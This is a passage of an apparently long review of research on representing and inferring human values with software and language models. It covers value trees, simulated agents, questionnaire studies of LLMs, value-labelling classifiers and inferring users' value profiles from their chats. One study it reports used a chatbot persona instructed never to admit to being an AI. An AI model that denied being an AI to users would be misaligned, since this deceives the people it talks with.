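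In the tree, fairness is at the top and these interpretations are below it. At the bottom are measurable properties, such as how a user's requests for help compare with their offers. A concept can have more than one parent: equal treatment, for instance, falls under both social justice and equality. Strictly speaking, the structure is therefore a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way links with no loops. Each concept can have an importance from −1 to 1, where a negative number means opposition, and the importance of a parent is the average for its children:

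importance of parent = sum of children's importances ÷ number of children

Averaging keeps a parent node's importance between the lowest and highest importance of its children. Each community can use the same tree with different numbers. In Osman and d'Inverno's illustration, the single mothers give 0.8 to keeping requests in proportion to offers and 0.7 to sharing work evenly. The group supporting older people gives 0 to the first and 0.9 to the second.

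The program can then measure how well someone's behaviour, or a whole community's, fits the value:

alignment = sum of (importance × degree of satisfaction) ÷ number of properties

Suppose proportionate requests have an importance of 1 and a satisfaction of 0.5, while even sharing has an importance of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.9. The alignment is (0.5 + 0.45) ÷ 2 = 0.475. Perfect behaviour would score 0.75 rather than 1, because the formula divides by the number of properties and not by their total importance. A community with different importances could have a different maximum, so comparing the two communities' scores could be misleading.

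A tree can represent disagreements that a list of weights can't. For the two people arguing about the factory, the welfare of the community could branch into jobs for one and clean air for the other. But someone has to write the properties and can easily write the wrong one. The published test for balanced give and take is that requests divided by offers must be greater than 1. Users who ask for more help than they offer would pass, which is the opposite of what the single mothers wanted. Dividing offers by requests instead corrects the mistake. A reader can find this mistake because the property is written out, but it would be much harder to find if a neural network had learned the same wrong rule.

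Building a tree also takes a lot of work from the people whose values it describes, which may be reasonable in a narrow field. Osman and d'Inverno are working with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona, who begin with four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. A tree for everything that matters to Mara would be far larger, and she would have to revise it whenever a new situation required a property nobody had thought of.

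### Values that fill and drain

A weighted sum always gives the same answer for the same options, but people seldom pursue one goal all the time. Someone who runs a charity may care little about power and still enjoy chairing a meeting now and then. Heidari and colleagues reproduce this variation by modelling each of a simulated person's values as a water tank.

The level in the tank, from 0 to 100, shows how well the person has satisfied the value lately. It falls by 5 at each time step and rises when they do something that serves the value. The urgency of a value depends on how far its level is below its importance:

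urgency = 100 × (importance − level) ÷ importance

The person attends to the most urgent value first. The published selection rule picks the least urgent value, which must be a mistake because it contradicts the text. An action raises a value's level by (100 − importance) × the size of the action's effect. The levels of important values therefore rise more slowly, so these values need attention more often.

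For example, a person might have an importance of 70 for universalism and 20 for power, with both tanks at a level of 35. Universalism then has an urgency of 50 and power −75, so the person acts on universalism. If the action has an effect size of 1, the universalism level rises by 30, to 65. Five steps later, with no further action, the levels have dropped to 40 for universalism and 10 for power. Power now has an urgency of 50 and universalism 43, so the person acts on power, although it matters much less to them overall.

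Heidari and colleagues used the tanks in a simulated fishing village, together with trees that connect four of Schwartz's values to jobs, donations and social events. In one version, power had an importance of 80 and universalism 30. The villagers organised as many commercial events as the rules allowed. Fewer of them became fishers, a job that serves universalism, so the fish factory had less fish to process and offered fewer jobs, and more people worked outside the village. Factory work serves tradition and outside work serves self-direction, two values the villagers rated equally. An observer who looked only at their jobs might wrongly conclude that they preferred self-direction.

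The simulation shows that simple rules can produce plausible behaviour, but it is not evidence that people's values drain at a steady rate, because the designers chose that rate. The idea suits stimulation or hedonism, which a person may well have had enough of after a long holiday, but it suits moral commitments badly, because someone who has told the truth all week does not usually feel free to lie afterwards. Heidari and colleagues also note that goals and norms govern most everyday behaviour, and that values mainly affect large decisions explicitly, such as moving house or changing jobs.

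### What a language model knows about values

A language model learns about human values during training, and what it learns is spread across billions of internal numbers rather than entered as a list. This general knowledge is different from the values the model's own answers show and from its picture of the person it is talking to, though the three are easy to confuse. Suppose Mara asks for career advice. A model may have learned that people who prize security dislike temporary contracts and still recommend a temporary job that helps others, because its answers tend to favour helping others. It might also recommend that job because it wrongly inferred from her message that she enjoys risk.

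Questionnaires can reveal some of a model's general knowledge. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave the 57-item PVQ to six language models, 300 times for each type of instruction. Some runs used only the questionnaire, while others told the model to answer as a person with a particular name or as someone who stresses one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The researchers mapped the correlations between values, as Schwartz does, and compared the result with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

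The table shows the difference between the two maps as a sum of squared distances, where 0 is a perfect match. These figures come from runs with some randomness in the models' answers.

| Model | Questionnaire only | Answering as a named person | Told to stress one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
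| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

When instructed to stress one value, the models rated it highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and distant values lowest. The average scores followed a sine curve around the circle, the same shape as the cosine rule produces. The instruction mentioned only one value, so the models must have learned from their training how the others relate to it.

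The poor match when models were given only the questionnaire is less informative than it looks, because Schwartz's circle describes differences between people, and 300 runs of one model with no character to play are more like one person filling in the form 300 times. Rozen and colleagues found that such runs either hardly varied or gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. They concluded that a language model is not an individual with a coherent set of priorities. All six models are now old, but the distinction between playing a character and having one's own priorities also applies to newer models.

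Knowing the circle could also lead a model to misjudge a real person. If it learned that Mara loves her independence and filled in her other nine values from the standard pattern, it would give her a low score for security, even if security also matters to her. This is the same error as in the reconstruction from two numbers, but here nobody could look up the formula that caused it.

### The values in a model's own answers

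In the studies covered by the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models tended to favour universalism, benevolence, conformity and security over power and achievement. However, their questionnaire answers often reflected different values from their open-ended conversations.

The choices of more recent models also depend on the setting. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, had eight models make 14,175 choices each between pairs of Schwartz's values. Universalism won most often in four models and security in the other four. In dilemmas about defence, security came first in six models, winning at least 95 percent of the time. Lee also gave the models five versions of each dilemma, with the same conditions but a different story. Across the whole study, they made the same choice in all five versions only 57 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the model.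 The models wrote the stories themselves, so their choices may partly reflect how vividly they described each side.

Priorities can also change when a model has to act. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared models answering multiple-choice questions with the same models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The same model could show strikingly different priorities in the two roles, even though the items were identical. Among the 14 models tested as agents, benevolence tended to rank among the three lowest of Schwartz's values, whereas seven of Lee's eight models ranked it third highest. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this contrast is only suggestive.

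Schwartz's values may not cover everything that distinguishes one language model from another. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes five values designed for these models. Some have close counterparts among Schwartz's values. Social responsibility correlates with benevolence at 0.65, and self-competence correlates with achievement at 0.66. Rationality has no close counterpart, because it correlates below 0.5 with every Schwartz value. A model's scores on Schwartz's ten values would therefore leave out something about how it answers, and they would not describe its user.

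### A model's picture of its user

Osman and d'Inverno's notation has one symbol for the values a person holds and another for the values someone else believes that person holds. Research on conversations needs the same distinction. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, separately counts 3,307 different values for the assistant and 2,483 for its users. Even the users' values do not form value profiles, because people can express a value in a conversation without treating it as a guiding principle in their lives.

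A model might form a picture of its user without ever putting it into words. As it reads a message, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, which determine what it writes next. An estimate of how much the user values tradition could correspond to a direction among these numbers: the further the activations lie in that direction, the higher the estimate. To look for one, researchers can collect conversations with people whose questionnaire scores they know, record the activations and fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the scores:

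estimated score = b + d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations, the numbers d₁ to dₙ define the direction, and b is a constant. The formula has the same form as the weighted sum for Mara's jobs. Unlike the ten values in that sum, which a designer chose, a single activation need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

A probe that predicts a user's values well may be detecting something else, such as the topic of the conversation. If someone asks for help with a speech praising old customs, the activations may reflect the topic of tradition, and the user may be a speechwriter who finds the customs absurd. A fair test therefore has to include people writing about values they do not share. It also has to show that the model uses the information. Researchers can check this by changing the activations along the direction the probe found and seeing whether the model's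 predictions about the user change. Developers also use this technique to steer a model's answers.

A written profile is easier to check, because Mara can read her ten scores and object to any of them. But giving a model her profile does not remove what it has already inferred from her messages. If the profile gives her a high score for security but the model has inferred that she likes taking risks, its advice may be based on either.

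## Can a program tell which values a piece of writing expresses?

A system that infers Mara's values from her messages first has to recognise which values a message expresses. Researchers also study this smaller task on its own. They have a program identify which of Schwartz's values a sentence or social media post expresses, or rate how strongly the text expresses each one. A text may express several values or none.

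A text can express values its author doesn't share, as when a speechwriter praises customs they find absurd. Inferring an author's own value profile therefore takes more evidence than the wording of one text. A value label also may not show whether the text supports or opposes that value. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people which values were relevant to posts on X (formerly Twitter), "either in support of or in opposition to" those values. A post attacking the monarchy could therefore score as high for tradition as one praising it.

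### From word lists to language models

Early programs counted words. In 2020 Vladimir Ponizovskiy and colleagues published the Personal Values Dictionary, a list of words for Schwartz's values that they developed from Facebook updates, blog posts, essays and book chapters. Anyone can inspect such a list, but it ignores context. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "party", which can mean a celebration or a political organisation. "Freedom of" and "freedom to" can also convey different values.

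A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label thousands of sentences, and training adjusts a neural network so that its labels match theirs as closely as possible. In 2022, Johannes Kiesel and colleagues released a set of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. They expanded it for the first ValueEval contest in 2023, in which research teams competed to predict the labels.

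The 2024 contest used ValuesML, a collection of 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. The 66 annotators all had research experience with values, and they first practised on flashcards of increasing difficulty. They labelled passages with Schwartz's nineteen narrower values and noted whether the text presented each value as attained or constrained. For example, a warning about a threat to the country presents security as constrained.

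Even these experts often disagreed. One thought a passage about hiring qualified drivers to get children to school safely expressed concern for other people, while another thought it expressed the security of society. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.546 for the ten basic values and 0.486 for the nineteen. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.667 is a common standard for reliable labels. Senior researchers then settled the disagreements by consulting the guidelines and their own earlier decisions, so some of the contest's "correct" answers are their judgments on passages the experts had labelled differently.

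Researchers usually score a classifier with F1, which penalises both missed values and false marks:

F1 = 2 × correct marks ÷ (program's marks + experts' marks)

Suppose the experts find security in 80 sentences and the program finds it in 50, of which 20 are correct. Its F1 for security is 40 ÷ 130, or 0.31. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all the values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. Rare values are a serious problem in ValuesML, where about half the sentences express no value and only 0.24 percent express humility.

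Language models let a developer put definitions of the values in the prompt instead of training a classifier on labelled examples. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compared the two approaches on the English version of ValuesML. The best trained classifier, a version of DeBERTa with 184 million adjustable numbers, scored 0.314. The best language model without training on the task scored 0.241, although the largest of the three tested had 123 billion adjustable numbers. All three language models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence of what today's models could do, especially if given examples to learn from.

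### Does Schwartz's theory improve the labels?

Classifiers normally decide separately whether a text expresses each value, although Schwartz's theory describes how the values relate. In three papers, Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso tested whether classifiers do better when given this information or other kinds of help. The table gives macro-F1 before and after some of the changes they tried.

| Change | Program | Before | After |
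|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring sets of values that fit the circle | DeBERTa | 0.293 | 0.294 |
| Detecting a broad group first, then the 11 values in it | DeBERTa | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Reading the whole document, not just the sentence | DeBERTa | 0.260 | 0.285 |
| Reading the whole document, not just the sentence | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.171 |
| Adding notes about values to the whole document | DeBERTa | 0.285 | 0.314 |
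| Adding notes about values to the sentence | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.215 | 0.241 |

To use the circle, Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, spaced the nineteen values evenly around it. DeBERTa first estimates the evidence for each value in a sentence. The program then compares possible sets of values and picks the one with the highest score:

score of a set = evidence for its values + bonus for neighbouring values − penalty for opposite values

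The experts marked one sentence only for power. On its own, DeBERTa also marked it for benevolence and universalism, which are opposite power on Schwartz's circle of values. The scoring rule removed those two labels.

The rule changed only about 357 of 14,569 test sentences, and the gain of 0.001 in macro-F1 could have been due to chance. The labels became more consistent with Schwartz's circle, by a measure that Yeste and Rosso devised, and arranging the values in a random order had almost no such effect. But the measure uses Schwartz's circle, so this result shows that the rule works as designed, not that the labels are more accurate. The rule can also remove a correct label. For example, a manifesto that promises both freedom of thought and a strong army expresses two opposed values, and the program may drop one of them if the evidence for it is weak.

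Schwartz's circle of values was no more helpful in training or prompting. When Yeste and Rosso built the circle into DeBERTa's training, a random order of the values did about as well as the real one. When they described the circle to the language model Qwen2.5 72B, the model marked more values per sentence, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.243 to 0.240.

Another approach is to detect a group of related values first, then the specific value. A program that has recognised conservation in a sentence only has to choose among security, tradition, conformity and their close neighbours. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried this in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, using the four higher-order values and four wider groups that each cover about half the circle. Some groups were fairly easy to detect, such as the pair Schwartz calls growth and self-protection, which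 averaged 0.58. Openness to change and conservation averaged only 0.42 (0.34 for openness and 0.50 for conservation), probably in part because openness appears in about 8 percent of sentences and conservation in about 20 percent.

Detecting the group first did not reliably help with the individual values, because a program that misses the group can no longer find any value in it. Suppose DeBERTa alone would find half of the sentences about security, and the program recognises conservation in 80 percent of those. The two-stage program then finds only 40 percent of the sentences about security. It may also mark fewer sentences wrongly, but in the experiment this did not make up for the loss. The two-stage program scored 0.004 to 0.018 lower than the direct one in seven of the eight groups, and 0.005 higher in the eighth. Yeste and Rosso trained each classifier only once and advise caution about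 differences below 0.01 to 0.02, but some of the losses were statistically significant.

Filtering out sentences that express no value gave a misleading improvement. The score for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77 on the sentences that passed the filter, because the filter had removed most of the sentences without values. On the full test set, the score stayed at 0.58.

Combining several classifiers was more dependable and raised the score for the growth values from 0.286 to 0.303. Yeste and Rosso also recommend tuning the threshold, the level of confidence at which the program marks a value as present. They credit tuning with raising the score for detecting whether a sentence has a social or personal focus, from 0.41 to 0.57. However, tuning alone raised the basic classifier's score only to 0.43, and the versions that reached 0.57 also used word lists or the names of people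 and organisations.

Giving the models extra text made a larger difference than using the circle or the clusters. With the whole document, DeBERTa could use clues from outside the sentence, but the language models did worse, perhaps because of the unrelated material. Adding notes about values raised every model's average score, by between 0.013 and 0.030. For each text, the program chose the two closest notes from a collection of 58 definitions, labelling tips and contrasts between similar values.

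Yeste and Rosso then replaced the chosen notes with random ones from the same collection. DeBERTa still scored 0.311, so it seems to benefit from seeing the definitions often during training, whichever ones they are. Gemma 3 12B, a language model they had not trained on the task, did clearly better with relevant notes than with random notes.

Notes can correct some of a program's labels but can also introduce errors. In one article, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to maintain its standard of living. DeBERTa at first marked this sentence as benevolence, but when given the document and a note about the security of society, it marked the sentence as security, as the experts had. In the same article, a commissioner admitted that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The experts had marked this sentence only as conformity, but with the notes DeBERTa wrongly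 added security.

### How far do readers agree?

Contest scores are calculated as if each sentence had a correct set of labels. Epstein and colleagues dropped this assumption and measured how much ordinary readers agree. They first collected posts from the feeds of 281 X users in the United States and removed those that were incomprehensible or unsuitable. They then sampled from the rest, favouring posts likely to express rare values. 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts. Each person rated 30 posts, giving 32,370 annotations, and scored each post on all nineteen values from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed).

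To compare two annotations of a post, the researchers used the rank correlation between their nineteen scores.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Two people | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| One person and GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
| One person and the calibrated model | 0.334 |

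Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Here the examples were the average ratings of 600 posts, the ones people agreed on most from a random selection of 1,000. The fine-tuned model agreed with individuals about as well as the average rating from eight or more other people did. This does not show that the model reads posts better than a person does, because the researchers trained it to predict averages. An average tends to be closer to each person's ratings than another individual's ratings are, because individual quirks cancel out.

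Epstein and colleagues call rank correlation an extremely conservative measure and advise using it only to compare methods. Most of the nineteen scores for a post are 0, so a small change to one score can move it past many others in the ranking. If one rater gives a single point to caring, another gives a single point to humility, and both give 0 to everything else, they agree on seventeen values, but their correlation is slightly below zero. If both give 0 to all nineteen values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the analysis leaves the case out.

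In raw scores, a person's rating of a value differed from the other raters' by 1.11 points on average, while the fine-tuned model's rating differed from the group's average by 0.76. People differed most over caring and humility, by about 1.6 points, and least over personal security, by 0.4, partly because they seldom saw it in a post.

The calibrated model adjusts these predictions to one reader. To choose its questions, the researchers had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on every value, which gave 570 pairs of a post and a value. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a large table of numbers, to identify 25 patterns that accounted for 86 percent of the disagreement. For each pattern, they kept the pair that showed it most strongly. Two of the resulting questions are how far the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects pleasure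 and how far it reflects novelty.

Each person answers the 25 questions once. For a new post, the fine-tuned model predicts the average reader's scores. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, then adjusts these scores using the person's answers. Each of the nineteen values has its own forest. The forests do not use the person's age, politics or own values.

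Epstein and colleagues tested the forests on posts left out of training, but the forests had already learned from the same readers' ratings of other posts. A reader's 25 answers may be distinctive enough to identify them, so the rise from 0.294 to 0.334 may overstate how much the answers would improve predictions for new readers.

How strongly raters held a value also predicted how likely they were to see it in a post for eight of the nineteen values: achievement, stimulation, and both kinds each of self-direction, power and security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. But Scharfbillig and colleagues found only weak and unsystematic links between the ValuesML experts' personal values and their labels. The experts' longer training may have reduced the effect, but a group of 66 is also too small to reveal a slight one.

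### Mistakes or different readings?

Some of the disagreement is probably error. The raters of the X posts had only brief training and could continue after getting just two of four test posts right. They also had to choose broad groups of values first and then saw only the detailed values within those groups, so one hasty choice at the start could set many scores to 0. Agreement rose when the researchers compared each person with a group average, as it would if individual errors cancelled out. But it would also rise if people shared a rough understanding of a post and sincerely disagreed about the details.

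The explanations some raters gave do suggest sincere differences, since these raters noticed different things that are really in the posts. When a post described a magnetic storm reaching the Earth, one rater valued it as useful information for others, while another was struck by the beauty of the northern lights. Another post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher, which one rater took as gratitude and another as a success story.

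Calibration adds stronger evidence. A person's answers about other posts can't predict random slips, so at least some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between readers. Those differences can still be mistakes. For example, someone might always count kindness to strangers as benevolence, which Schwartz reserves for people one is close to, and a calibrated model would learn to repeat the error. The gain from calibration was also small, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Asking the same people about the same posts some weeks later would help separate carelessness from lasting differences, since careless raters would often contradict themselves.

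Epstein and colleagues conclude that not every text has a single correct label, and that a model should predict what a particular reader would see. Scharfbillig and colleagues also attribute disagreement over labels partly to interpretation, but they have experts settle it so that they can compare texts across nine languages. A political scientist comparing manifestos needs one standard, while an assistant that picks out posts about tradition for Mara has to predict what she would count as tradition. Neither approach shows what the writer of a post cares about, and Yeste and Rosso warn against treating a program's labels as evidence that a person holds a value.

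## Can a program work out a person's values from their conversations and posts?

Even if a program labels the values in Mara's messages correctly, it still has to work out which of them are her own and how much each one matters to her. This second task, estimating a person's value profile from evidence such as their writing, is called value inference. Researchers usually test it by comparing the program's estimates with the same people's questionnaire answers.

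### Counting words

For *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd, Wilson and colleagues recruited 767 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each person spent at least six minutes writing about the values that guided their life, and another six writing about what they had done in the past week. They also filled in the Schwartz Value Survey. A program looked for words that tended to occur together in the values essays and found 16 themes, including faith, empathy, honesty and work. A person's score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

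The themes matched the survey in roughly the expected way. People who used many religious words tended to score high on tradition and low on self-direction. Those who used more words about honesty tended to score higher on benevolence, and those who used more words about money and enjoyment tended to score higher on stimulation. But these correlations were weak, between 0.1 and 0.2. Boyd and colleagues had expected much closer agreement between two measures of the same thing.

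Boyd and colleagues mostly blame the survey, which makes people rate a fixed list of values. Many people answering in their own words might say that they want to be a good mother or to work hard. One respondent, "Participant Z", wrote an essay about treating people morally, earning money honestly and staying positive. Boyd and colleagues saw a coherent outlook in the essay and no particularly strong values in the survey scores. But Participant Z's centred score for power was −1.72, far below the other nine, and the highest score was 0.88 for self-direction, which the essay does not mention. Each method seems to have picked up something the other missed.

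Later tests with the Personal Values Dictionary, the word list for Schwartz's values, gave similar results. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) had 106 students in New Zealand write about a good experience and a great challenge in their lives. The dictionary scores correlated with the students' PVQ answers at only 0.07 on average. The average was 0.12 in a second study of life stories, and 0.01 when people made up stories in response to ambiguous material. Achievement was more prominent in the life stories than in the questionnaires, probably because stories about challenges tend to be about success.

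Fischer and colleagues also cite earlier tests of the dictionary. Its scores correlated with survey answers at 0.10 to 0.16 for Facebook updates, and at 0.12 to 0.31 for essays in which people described their values. The dictionary therefore worked best when people had been asked directly what they valued, but people seldom write about that to a chatbot.

IBM used to sell a service, Personality Insights, that scored an author's personality and values from a sample of their text. IBM closed it to new users on 1 December 2020 and set a deadline one year later for deleting what remained, according to its technical documentation page *Class PersonalityInsightsV3*. The closure is not evidence that the scores were wrong. Sean Sodha, replying to Jones (2020) in the IBM user forum thread *Watson PI Deprecated*, wrote that the service was ending because it had been "frozen" for several years.

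### A month of conversation

Language models can use context that is lost when words are only counted. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether this is enough to recover a value profile from small talk. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that played a curious friend. Day's instructions did not mention values and told it never to admit to being an AI. The participants were in their twenties, came from 15 cultural backgrounds and sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics such as work, friends, games and food.

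Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's conversations and filled in the 57-item PVQ on their behalf. For each item, it wrote a reply in the person's voice and gave a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and its evidence. Yun and colleagues compared these scores with the participants' own answers.

The model gave exactly the same answer 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Rolling a die for each item would match exactly 17 percent of the time and come within one point at most half the time. Yun and colleagues also compared the order of the values, instead of single answers, and found a rank correlation of about 0.58.

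That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because people tend to rank values similarly. Fischer and colleagues note that benevolence usually comes first in surveys, followed by self-direction and universalism. These are also Mara's top three values. A program could name them without reading anything she wrote, simply by describing a typical person, and its profile would have a fairly high rank correlation with her own.

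A better test is whether the model can tell participants apart. For each value, Yun and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Large errors count for more, with a miss of three points adding nine times as much disagreement as a miss of one. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a program that gave everyone the same answer would score 0, however close that answer was. The table shows some of the nineteen values. Its last column shows how consistently participants answered the three items for each value, with 1 meaning perfect consistency.

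| Value | Within one point | Kappa | Consistency of people's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Stimulation | 61.9% | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Benevolence: caring | 76.2% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Power: resources | 49.2% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Security: societal | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Face | 50.8% | 0.07 | 0.78 |
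| Self-direction: thought | 74.6% | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The average kappa across all nineteen values is about 0.25. The model's estimates came within one point far more often for independent thought than for humility, but they barely distinguished people who valued independent thought more from those who valued it less. Presumably almost everyone in this young, educated group said they liked to form their own opinions, so a high estimate was nearly always close. Their answers to the three items were also so inconsistent that the model had little to match. With only 20 people, the exact order of the values in the table is uncertain.

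The model also tended to overestimate how much participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that its training data biased it towards openness to change. An assistant with this bias would be most likely to misjudge religious or traditional users, and the study probably included few of them.

Each participant also saw two unlabelled charts of their values, one from their own survey answers and one from the model's, and chose the one that represented them better. Fifteen chose the chart from their own answers and five chose the model's. One of the five had misread some survey questions. Another, who was Korean, said Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale and that she would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. One woman who preferred her own chart said she had shown Day only small parts of herself.

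### A profile or a chat history?

Yun and colleagues also used the two kinds of evidence to imitate the participants. They based one persona on a person's chat history and another only on the person's nineteen survey scores. For comparison, a third persona had random value scores, and a fourth was meant to hold the opposite of the person's views. All four personas answered five questions. Two were the same for everyone, and participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a possible friend. The participants then rated how much each answer was like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which persona had given it.

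| Persona | Duties of the wealthy | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

The persona based on nineteen value scores did almost as well as the one based on a month of chat messages. The chat persona's small lead may not come from representing participants' values better, because they rated content and style together. It could copy their turns of phrase and mention a love of national parks or a fear of heights. Some participants also asked factual questions. One woman asked for the persona's personality type, which can't be worked out from value scores.

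The survey persona had the advantage of accurate scores, since participants had supplied them. The experiment therefore suggests that a value profile helps to guess what someone would say about wealth or community, but it does not show that a model could have worked out the same profile from the chats.

### Where the model went wrong

Participants could read the model's reasoning for every answer, so Yun and colleagues could trace many of the errors to their source. One man said a secure and stable country was important to him and gave that item a 5. The model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. It couldn't answer that it didn't know, so it had to give a score, and it treated his silence as indifference. But people rarely discuss national security with a friend, even if they would be very upset to lose it.

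Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. One participant rated the importance of being wealthy 5, but the model rated it 2 for him, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab for lunch. He called the connection "super forced". The model's answers to the three items about wealth also contradicted one another. It seems to have treated being rich, having the power that money brings and showing off as separate wishes, whereas people who endorsed one tended to endorse the others.

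The model could also recognise a feeling but attribute it to the wrong motive. A woman had told Day that she lived as if she were "embarrassed to exist". With 95 percent confidence, the model gave her a 6 for how important it was to her that nobody should ever shame her. She had given the item a 3 and explained that she didn't much care what others thought of her. The item measures the value called face, which concerns public image, whereas her shame was private. Similarly, the model gave a 5 for wanting power over people to a man who enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react. He had given himself a 2, and the model's own explanation mentioned that he was curious and did not want to exploit anyone.

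Sometimes participants thought the model had inferred too little. One man rated protecting nature 6 and was surprised that the model gave it a 2, because he had talked about meditation and felt the two had a lot in common. But many people who meditate aren't environmentalists, so this inference would have been no safer than the one about the kebab. Another man was impressed that the model correctly gave national security a 5, based on his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. Such inferences will sometimes be right, but the model's explanation may sound just as convincing when they are wrong.

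The model's reasoning convinced the man who had never mentioned national security. After reading it, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but the model's only evidence was his silence. Yun and colleagues regard the case as a clear example of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own.

Models newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro may well make fewer forced connections. They still cannot find evidence of a person's values in conversations that contain none, but they could be allowed to leave an answer blank.

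### Different values for different people

Participants talked only to Day, a chatbot that acted as a friend. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied how the picture of a person's values changes depending on whom they are talking to. They collected 79 chat logs from 18 people, mostly students, with three to seven logs from each. The logs were of conversations with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups on services such as WhatsApp and Discord.

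The system splits each log into separate conversations wherever there is a gap of more than two hours. A language model, Gemma 3 27B, then rates how strongly the person demonstrates each of the ten basic values in each conversation. A 5 means strongly, a 1 means that the person rejects the value or acts against it, and −1 means that there is no evidence. The model also judges, from 0 to 100, how revealing the whole conversation is (its insight) and how much evidence there is for each value. A rating's weight in the final profile depends on both:

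weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insight ÷ 100) × evidence ÷ 100

Suppose Mara and her mother have a long talk about a family wedding. The model rates it 5 for tradition, with an insight score of 100 and an evidence score of 80, which gives it a weight of 0.8. A quick joke about Christmas cards gets a 2, with an insight score of 25 and an evidence score of 50, so its weight is 0.2. The weighted average is 4.4, while a simple average would be 3.5. Mara therefore shows a lot of tradition with her mother, although it is one of the lowest values in her PVQ profile.

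The option to answer −1, for no evidence, did not work at first. In tests on the researchers' own chats, 38 percent of Gemma's other ratings were 1s, and for about 70 percent of these, the stronger model GPT-5.2 found no evidence either way. Gemma was mistaking silence for indifference, like the model that did so with national security. When Koo and colleagues added an explicit warning to the instructions, the number of 1s fell from 767 to 359.

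Koo and colleagues tested whether the profiles differed between relationships by having a program try to match conversations it had not seen to the right person or group, using only the value ratings. It succeeded 36.8 percent of the time, against 23.0 percent for guessing. They also asked participants, before showing them any results, whether they displayed more of a certain value towards one contact than another. Leaving out neutral answers, 71.2 percent of the replies agreed with the system about the direction of the difference, against 50 percent for guessing. The questions covered the largest differences the system found for each person, so it may do worse on subtler ones.

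The study also reports a rank correlation of 0.81, which measures agreement between models rather than accuracy. Koo and colleagues had twelve language models rate four of the researchers' own chat logs and compared the models' average profiles with one another. The models put the values in a similar order, but they could all be making the same mistake. For example, one participant's log contained threatening religious language from a private joke about the film *The Exorcist*, and any model that saw only the text might take it literally.

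Participants often explained the differences by the role they had played. A student who led one group project and was an ordinary member of another showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led. A member of a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible scored high on achievement because that was what the group talked about. The same score could also mean different things. One woman's security score reflected cautious requests for permission in one working relationship and concern about data privacy in another.

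Some values come up in chat much less often than others. The model found evidence about self-direction, stimulation and conformity in more than 94 percent of conversations, but about universalism in only 21 percent and tradition in 18 percent. This may be another reason why Yun and colleagues' model underestimated tradition, since it had to give a score even when the subject hadn't come up. People may also discuss important subjects outside chat. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything serious.

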